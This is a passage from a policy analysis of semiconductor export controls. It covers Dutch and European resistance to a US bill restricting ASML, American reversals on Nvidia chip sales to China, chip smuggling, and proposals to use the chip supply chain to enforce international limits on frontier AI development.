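The Dutch government formally rejected the US bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the harm to ASML. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping it (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

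Other European governments supported the Dutch. EU trade ministers discussed the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, on 30 November, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Sjoerdsma said that his colleagues had accepted the issue as a European problem, according to *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, from the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that every EU instrument remained available, though France would not act impulsively. Without naming the United States, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure.

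These objections are mostly about who decides. Šefčovič said that the EU shared the aim of keeping dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, and that its controls did not leak. In June the United States had accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied this, and nobody had published evidence for it by the time Šefčovič spoke. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued instead in October that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines.

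American lawmakers dispute that the Netherlands can protect ASML by continuing to sell. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, told the Dutch newspaper FD that Beijing would "inevitably" use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. On 12 November, he and the chairmen of the foreign affairs and intelligence committees urged Congress to pass the bill. Both he and Dassen have an interest in their forecasts, and each could be partly right.

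Japan's position is harder to separate from its other disputes with China. In September 2026 China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent. It had already tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* connects the measures to remarks that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made in 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan, rather than to chip controls. The dispute may leave Japan with less to lose by offending China further, or it may make Japan want to avoid another dispute while this one lasts.

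China has opposed the bill publicly and courted the Netherlands. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called American restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" on 17 November, and Chinese officials have also described the bill as "technological terrorism". In Beijing, Berendsen and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a joint declaration that reaffirmed talks on export controls. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times argued that American pressure was making allies less willing to cooperate. The newspaper's owners have an interest in promoting that view, but Dutch ministers were saying something similar.

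The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly China could hurt European industry. After the Dutch government intervened in 2025 in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's chips. These chips are simple and cheap but common in cars, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. A servicing ban could have a similar effect without Chinese retaliation. The bill covers all the facilities of companies such as SMIC, including those that make ordinary chips for foreign customers, so a broken machine there could hold up products unrelated to AI.

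### Proposals for a standing group

The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot easily take over the chip controls. Its members can usually add items only once a year, the process can take up to three years, and its founding document rules out measures directed against any particular state. Some governments have tried coordinating controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

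CSIS argued in 2023 that the understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could grow into a new regime with fewer members. It wanted Germany to join because German companies make key components for chipmaking tools, and South Korea because it makes advanced chips and some tools. Ideally, it wanted the whole EU to join. Just Security proposed a similar group, modelled on CoCom. A small group could add a tool to its controls within months, and regular meetings would give the allies a say before Washington writes its next rule.

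Such a group would still have to choose a voting rule. If every member had a veto, as in CoCom, the Netherlands could keep servicing off the list. If a majority could bind the rest, the Netherlands would have to accept from its allies collectively what it refuses from the United States. EU membership would add another difficulty, because EU-wide export restrictions need the consent of all member states, and Article 9 leaves each free to act alone or not at all. The MATCH Act's test of the "same practical effect" would partly avoid these problems, since each government could meet a shared standard through its own law. The Senate text even states that a diplomatic agreement, helped by positive incentives, is the best path. But it sets the standard before the talks begin and would have the United States judge whether it had been met.

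One group already exists, Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among its members when Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on 23 June 2026. The Dutch had waited so that they could join with the European Commission, which did so the same day. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The Dutch cabinet hoped that joining would present it as a reliable partner and help persuade Congress that existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

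A country that joins Pax Silica can expect safer supplies whether or not it refuses to sell anything to China, whereas complying with the MATCH Act means losing sales. Governments are probably quicker to join an arrangement like Pax Silica for that reason, so membership is weak evidence that they are willing to give up sales to China.

### Free riding, coercion or shared interest

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that smaller allies will leave most of the burden to the United States. Japan took nine months to act and the Netherlands took eleven, which fits the prediction, as do looser licences and continued servicing. But the Netherlands has refused to export EUV machines, the most valuable single input, since 2019. It could not have left that to the United States, which makes none. The theory works better for etching tools, which Japanese and American companies both make, than for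 EUV.

If the allies had followed only because of coercion, their controls should track American pressure, and some do. The Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale after pressure from Washington, and the American rule applied directly to South Korea's memory makers. Successful threats often leave no trace, so pressure may explain more of the 2023 understanding than its friendly public presentation suggests. Yet American pressure on the Dutch is heavier now than in 2019, and they are resisting more openly. Other European governments back them, much as the countries that defied Reagan over the Siberian pipeline in 1982 supported each other, and complying would cost them much more than giving up one sale.

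If states follow the controls out of shared interest, those most afraid of China should do the most. This is close to Gowa's argument about trade with rivals. Taiwan is the most exposed and has been the most willing to follow American controls, while the Netherlands, which is farthest away, has fought hardest against new restrictions. South Korea fits this pattern less well. It is close to China and depends on American protection, but it had no equivalent controls when the United States issued its December 2024 rules, perhaps because its companies own factories in China.

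The best evidence comes from the year and a half after December 2024, when Washington made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking tools and the Trump administration even considered relaxing them. If the Dutch had been acting only out of fear, this was a good time to resume EUV sales, or at least to drop the licences on DUV machines. They did neither, which suggests that they see some benefit in the controls. But they did not extend the controls to servicing, even though a ban would have cost ASML only a few per cent of its sales. They may also have kept the existing controls out of habit, which Keohane argued can sustain an institution, or because the foreign direct product rule remained in force.

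The record fits Olson's account of a group that supplies some of a good but too little. Each ally has refused the sales it thinks are worth refusing, and American pressure has led to further restrictions where the ally had little to lose or Washington could reach the companies directly. If the MATCH Act becomes law, it will show how much more pressure can achieve. The Dutch response over the summer of 2027 will be informative but not conclusive, because a government that matches the American rules to keep control over its own licences may enforce them half-heartedly.

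## Has the United States kept to its own controls?

The MATCH Act would hold the allies to American limits on chipmaking tools, but the United States has reversed its policy on its own limits on finished AI chips more than once. In Olson's theory, a privileged group gets its collective good only as long as its largest member wants it enough to bear the burden of providing it. No other state can take over the American role, because American companies design nearly all the accelerators that China would want to import.

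### Chips designed to fit the rules

American rules measure an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Fast links matter because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best chips, the A100 and H100, to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, with their computing power unchanged.

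A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the test on links and added one on computing power per unit of chip area, so that companies couldn't sell several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the new rule, but its memory supplies data faster than the H100's does, which makes it useful for running trained models.

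### Permission for a price

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, but in August it agreed to let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). VectorShift, summarising Nvidia's earnings call that November, reports H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter. Large orders had not come because of politics and Chinese competition.

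In December 2025, after a meeting with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each licence application for such chips instead of presuming refusal. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials set these limits to fit chips already on sale, a reversal from 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits.

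The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the country. The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the tariff is a tax on imports.

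| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls chips with high TPP and fast links | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Drops the test on links and adds one on density | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Says it will not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
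| November 2025 | Suspends for a year a rule on affiliates of listed companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 licences case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad | Tighter |

The November 2025 suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own new controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set it to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That description is fair for the whole period, but between May 2025 and January 2026 Washington mostly loosened its controls.

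### What reached China

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. If exporters kept to the limit of one chip for China for every two for American customers, those customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

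Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that this figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not only the H200. The figure probably leaves out most of the stock in Hong Kong, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for several times that.

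On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The sales had been about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Few H200s reached mainland China legally, but American policy had little to do with that. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers and could change its mind, and Nvidia's halt did not change the January rule.

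### Smuggled servers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. The US government has investigated Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for smuggling.

On 1 December, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day and contradicted him, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain in which the chips pass through "our customers' customers' customer".

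WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives Huang's account of Megaspeed. He learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

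The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, smugglers brought in more chips that year than the ten approved companies would have received legally at 10,000 each. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that middlemen smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips.

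The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for all its work, of which AI chips are a small part, was about $190 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the value of those servers. In the earlier example, policing state 4 cost 8 a year, which state 1 could easily afford. Washington can likewise afford much more policing than it has paid for, so the weak enforcement reflects its priorities more than its means.

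Companies also bear some of the cost. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and developed Fleet Intelligence, software to help detect smuggling. Nvidia would probably have done less without the scandal, since it profits as much from a smuggled chip as from a legal one until someone catches the smuggler.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company that can rent time on a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that is the full power of about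 750 H200s.

According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because American officials consider smuggling through those countries unusually likely.

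The rule has gaps. It exempts systems that recommend products and videos. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unlinked data centres, though it would struggle to train one large model across them. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule's strictness depends on which officials decide.

It may nevertheless restrict far more computing than the H200 decision released. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is 10 to 14 per cent of that business's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and several times the revenue from licensed sales to China. Some of the loss would come from customers in the five countries with no connection to China. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

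### What refusing costs, and the case for selling

In November 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $57 billion, so China might have added about 22 per cent to its annual sales. A year later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and $50 billion would have added 11 per cent. The actual loss was smaller still because other customers were queuing for every chip.

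Toolmakers have more to lose. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34 per cent. They probably supplied more of that market from factories in other countries. Their customers include many factories that make ordinary chips, which American rules restrict less.

Lost chip sales therefore do not explain the decisions of 2025 well, because Nvidia was already selling everything it could make. Nvidia's lobbying and the truce with Beijing explain them better. The government's own cut seems too small to have mattered much, since a 25 per cent tariff on all $2.4 billion would have raised about $600 million in the quarter.

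Huang also argued that selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese developers would leave Huawei with fewer customers, less income and fewer people improving its software, while a ban would give it the whole Chinese market. Developers who build AI systems on Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a similar case in January 2026, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

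Kessler's policy allowed AI chip sales to China, but with safeguards. Washington still barred Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. It also limited volume, so that of the chips the two countries bought, American customers would get at least two-thirds of any approved model and all of the newer ones. Chips also become outdated sooner than the machines that make them. On that reasoning, it was consistent for the United States to sell H200s while asking the Dutch to withhold DUV machines.

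Some critics doubted Huang's motives. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said he didn't consider him "an objective, credible source" on the question, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Others stressed the value of computing power. Senator Pete Ricketts credits the American lead in AI largely to the country's dominance in computing power, which sales to China would reduce.

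The strongest reply to Huang's argument is that SMIC could not meet demand in 2026 and Huawei was selling all the AI chips it could get. Imported H200s would therefore mostly have added to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Huang's argument works better over a longer period, because the prospect of a protected market attracts money for new factories. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI processors, raised $1.13 billion on the Shanghai stock market in December 2025, and its shares rose by 500 per cent on the first day.

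Beijing refused the H200s to help its own chipmakers, so it evidently agrees with Huang that imports would hold them back. But because Beijing can decline American chips, the United States can't keep China dependent by offering to sell them. Washington's ban on the H20 in April 2025, and its reversal soon afterwards, can only have strengthened Beijing's view that American supplies are unreliable.

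### When the largest member sells too

In the weakest-link example, where denial needed all five states, state 1 gained 45 from denial and gave up sales worth 20. If its forgone sales rose to 50, it would lose 5 by refusing to sell, so it would sell, as state 4 does. Denial would still be worth 100 and cost 92, so the group as a whole would gain from it.

States 2, 3 and 5 can still save it if they pay each of the other two a little more than it loses. If each gives 2.5, they can pay 5.25 to state 1 and 2.25 to state 4.

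| State | Gain from denial | Sales it gives up | Net gain if all refuse | Payment | Net gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 50 | −5 | receives 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | pays 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 5 | pays 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | −2 | receives 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | pays 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

No state can make the payments alone, because they come to more than 7 and none has more than 5 to spend. Any two of states 2, 3 and 5 could make them together, so each may hope that the other two will. The group was privileged and is now intermediate. It also has very little room for error, because nothing is left if somebody still has to spend 8 a year on enforcement. Snidal thought that a leader's decline could push smaller states to share the burden, but here they would have to pay the leader to take part.

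This can happen even if sales don't rise. If they stay at 20 and state 1's gain from denial falls from 45 to 15, state 1 again loses 5 by refusing to sell. The whole group would gain 70 at a cost of 62, for the same net gain of 8. This version fits the United States better, since Nvidia could easily sell its chips elsewhere. An American government that believes sales keep China dependent, or that values a trade truce more than before, gains less from denial even if nothing has changed in China.

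### How the partners see it

When Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, attacked the MATCH Act in parliament on 26 November, he also accused the United States of a double standard for imposing new restrictions on its allies while very advanced American AI chips went to China. "Dat rijmt niet" ("that doesn't add up"), he said, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). Chinese state media quickly repeated the charge.

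The charge was partly out of date. Nvidia had announced nine days earlier that it had stopped these shipments, and Washington had just restricted access through data centres abroad. American officials could add that US companies gave up chip and tool sales in 2022, before the Netherlands gave up any DUV sales. But the Dutch have consistently refused EUV sales since 2019, while Washington banned the H20, allowed it and then approved a much more powerful chip within a year.

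Besides fairness, partners have practical reasons to care whether the United States keeps to its own controls. When the United States sells finished chips, a Dutch refusal to sell machines achieves less, at least until those chips become outdated. The Dutch would also bear losses to support a policy that an American president could trade away at his next summit.

Past sanctions suggest that partners notice when the United States makes exceptions for its own exports, as they did with Reagan's grain sales. Yet the Dutch did not drop their existing controls after the H200 decision. Besides believing that there was a double standard, Sjoerdsma had another reason to raise it, because it is a good argument against a bill he would oppose anyway.

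The Nvidia affair has still hurt his case. Sjoerdsma said it had swayed the debate in Washington, and the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). ASML may therefore lose sales partly because an American company failed to control its own sales.

Some members of Congress have also tried to bind the United States to its controls. In December 2025 six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have barred licences, for at least 30 months, for chips more powerful than those already allowed. Bloomberg reported in the same week that negotiators would drop limits on Nvidia's and AMD's sales from that year's defence bill. A year later two other bills had support from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip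 smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where advanced chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block export licences for them, much as it can with arms sales.

Such laws would give the allies more certainty than the rules since 2022 have, because a president can reverse a Commerce Department rule within months, as happened with the H20, but needs Congress to change a law. The Overwatch Act would still leave each sale to politicians, who may one day want a trade deal as much as the White House did in 2025. The Dutch could more easily rely on a fixed limit like the one in the SAFE Chips Act, at least for the 30 months it would last.

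## Could the same five states enforce limits on AI development itself?

The controls described so far keep chips from particular countries, above all China, and leave American companies free to build whatever AI they can. Some researchers want to use the same supply chain to stop anyone, including American companies, from developing AI that could cause a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contrasts two views. One is that a coalition of democracies led by the United States should be the first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every intellectual task. The other is that superintelligence is extremely dangerous to develop, whoever does it, so governments need an agreement that includes China, and perhaps a worldwide moratorium.

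People who hold the first view can count denying China chips as a success in itself, but those who hold the second may think it makes matters worse. TSMC's most advanced production lines were fully booked in 2026, so a chip that China doesn't get goes to another customer, quite possibly an American company racing to build the same kind of AI.

### Two collective goods

Denying chips to a rival and limiting dangerous AI everywhere are both collective goods for the five producer states, but their costs fall on different members. Existing arrangements aim to deny chips to rivals. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the American-led supply chain group as an attempt to draw a political and material perimeter around the semiconductor sector. Such a perimeter restricts the countries outside it much more than those inside.

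In the five-state example, suppose state 1 hosts most of the leading AI developers. Limits everywhere would protect all five states from an accident in state 1 as well as from the rival, so each would gain more than it does from denial alone. But state 1 would also have to hold back its own companies, which would cost it 50 on top of the 20 it loses by not selling to the rival. The other four would sell less to state 1's developers, and state 4, which makes most of the chips, would lose the most.

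| State | Net gain from denial alone | Gain from limits everywhere | Cost of limits everywhere | Net gain from limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | −2 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 155 | 140 | 15 |

State 1 had 25 to spend on enforcing denial, but it has nothing to spend on enforcing the wider limits and would want at least 10 in compensation before taking part. States 2, 3 and 5 could cover the losses of states 1 and 4 out of their combined gain of 30, but nobody could then punish state 1 for breaking its promise.

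The result depends on how dangerous state 1's government thinks the technology is. If it valued the limits at 90 instead of 60, it would come out 20 ahead and could again pay for enforcement. Most of the disagreement about whether such limits are feasible is therefore about whether governments, especially Washington, will come to fear AI that much.

### Chips in return for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed using chip exports to spread AI regulation from one country to another. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would then check whether each country's oversight met a common standard. Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, producers would sell advanced AI chips in quantity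 only to countries that passed. A country that failed could qualify later by improving its rules.

The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states without International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Belfield thinks the chip version would be easier to run because fewer companies make the key inputs. It would also affect very little ordinary trade, since he and his colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip.

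Access to chips is a selective incentive. Suppose a country values its yearly supply of new chips at 12 and could earn 7 by hosting companies that want to escape oversight elsewhere. If producers sell to everyone, it can host those companies and still get the chips. If producers sell only to certified countries, it would have to give up 12 to earn 7, so it accepts oversight even if it doesn't care about the risks of AI.

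Pamela Oliver's work on incentives suggests that rewards become expensive when a group needs everyone to contribute. Using chip access as the reward largely avoids this problem, because the recipients pay the producers for it. The producers bear a cost only when they refuse a sale, and during a shortage another buyer will usually take the chips.

Belfield gives several reasons why producer states would agree. They would not want dangerous AI built abroad without safeguards, since it could harm them too. Those that regulate their own developers would not want a foreign "compute haven" (like a tax haven, but for computing power) to undercut them. Once the agreement exists, a state that stays out also risks losing its own access to chips. The undercutting argument is weaker for the Netherlands and Taiwan, which host none of the leading developers and would mostly be protecting other countries'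 companies.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines a similar threat with a larger reward. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and deny chips and large-scale cloud computing to countries that didn't. They would also share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries, through subsidised access, help with local uses or cash. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply. Unlike chip sales, cash costs the giver more with each new member. O'Keefe warns that a country might take the shared assets and then leave.

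Chip access should work best as an incentive for countries that want many advanced chips and cannot make them. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy large numbers but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. He expects them to resent the condition. China is a much harder case. Beijing has already declined most of the H200s that Washington approved with few conditions, so it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors to get them. It might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's newest chips, which Washington still withholds.

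Belfield also wrote that smuggling was relatively small, a common view in September 2024 that is hard to defend now, given Nvidia's admission in December 2026 and the estimates of smuggling in 2024. To counter smuggling, he proposes a register that records each advanced chip from factory to destruction, with random audits, and makes the last registered holder responsible for a missing chip. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

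### When the enforcer hosts the developers

Five of those six companies are American. O'Keefe lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leading frontier developers, and describes all four as American. The United States would therefore be both the strongest enforcer of a worldwide limit and the country with the most AI development to restrict. Restricting chip access cannot discipline the United States as it does the United Arab Emirates, because American companies design the chips. If the other members of Chips for Peace expelled the United States, they would lose their main supplier.

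Washington might not need the other four states to agree to more than the present controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that strong export controls, together with very good protection against the theft of AI models, could preserve the American lead. The federal government could then control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while, and the five states would be what Olson calls a privileged group.

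That argument requires a long lead and a government willing to use it for restraint. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They think the safety problems could take decades to solve. A longer lead would help, but it would also give American companies and officials more reason to exploit it instead of pausing. The rules on the H20 and H200 chips also show how quickly the US government's view of its own interest can change.

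O'Keefe acknowledges part of this difficulty. His plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, and he expects governments to be tempted to go easy on their national champions. He also suggests that the allies may want formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members. Such procedures would help the allies notice unilateral action and object to it, but the allies would still need something to withhold if Washington ignored them.

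### Could the other four withhold chips from the United States?

The five states have the means, since one well-enforced refusal to supply is enough. Taiwan could stop most of the supply of advanced accelerators by itself. If South Korea refused to sell high-bandwidth memory, the world would have about a fifth of its present supply until the American company Micron could expand. A Dutch refusal would work more slowly because TSMC would keep the EUV machines it already has, and the Netherlands would have to refuse to supply Taiwan in order to affect the United States.

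Taiwan and South Korea could therefore act fastest, but they rely most on American protection. The Netherlands is safer, but withholding its input would take years to have an effect. Washington could also respond with the foreign direct product rule, which it has so far used against sales to China, or withhold design software, without which TSMC's customers could not design their next chips.

A state would hesitate to act alone. In the example, State 3's net gain from worldwide limits is 10, so a tariff that costs it 20 would leave it worse off than if it had done nothing. The four states would be safer acting together, as Reagan's allies were over the Siberian pipeline. State 1's best reply is to offer one of them an exemption.

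Several writers have suggested that middle powers, meaning countries with influence but no prospect of matching the United States or China, should combine their chokepoints. *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's proposal in *The Economist* to combine ASML, South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. The coalition would use its leverage to bargain for access to the best American AI, so it might have little interest in limiting AI development. *The Future's Not Set* also warns that the United States could pick off its members one by one.

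A newsletter from the research group Forethought goes further, arguing that if Washington denies middle powers access to frontier AI and Beijing offers it, they should stop sending AI chips to the United States and be ready to side with China. Taiwan could hardly do that, and without Taiwan the threat would be much weaker. The plan comes closer to limiting development when it calls for the middle powers to use their leverage to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help either great power disempower them. This would restrict how the great powers build AI without stopping them from building it.

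Campaigners against superintelligence have proposed a coalition to limit AI development directly. It would start without either great power and take effect once its members had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. Members would agree on penalties in advance, from export controls to a full embargo, and impose them together so that any retaliation fell on all of them. The four chip-producing allies have far too few people to meet the population threshold, so they would have to recruit India or many smaller countries. That would take time, and a coalition that size would lose the advantages of a small group.

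*Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested whether middle powers can use their chokepoints as leverage over leading powers, and uses the negotiations over ASML between 2022 and 2024 as a case. In those talks, Washington asked the Dutch to withhold machines from China. The talks show that a small state can slow a large ally down and narrow what it agrees to, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it could withhold something from that ally.

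The United States also has an advantage in money. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state directs. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. No group of middle powers can match that, which is why chokepoints look attractive to them. But much of that money pays for Taiwanese chips, South Korean memory and, indirectly, Dutch machines, so these countries would lose their best customers if they cut off American AI companies.

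### Chips already in data centres

Refusing to sell new chips does not immediately stop companies from using the ones they already have. Belfield thinks this matters little because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company without them falls behind within a few years, or even months. That is a good argument if the goal is to keep a rival behind, but a limit on dangerous AI has to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of capability, and a company far behind its competitors may still reach it.

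The institute's draft agreement measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and would ban any run above 10^24, which is less than some 2025 models used. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to do that many operations at half their top speed. Several Chinese internet companies each legally received 10,000 H200s, which have the same computing power per chip. Running at half speed, each company's chips could reach 10^24 operations in a little over a day. They could reach 10^26, a common threshold for extra scrutiny when Belfield wrote, in about four months.

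The American stock is much larger, probably at least 1.2 million H200s, which could in principle perform 10^26 operations in a day. These chips are spread across many owners and sites and are used for other things, but even if Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply any more chips, American developers would have plenty of computing power for years.

Old chips also become more useful as methods improve. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. Suppose a country that can't buy new chips loses a quarter of its old ones annually. It keeps three-quarters of its chips, each of which achieves three times as much, so its effective computing power is

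0.75 × 3 = 2.25

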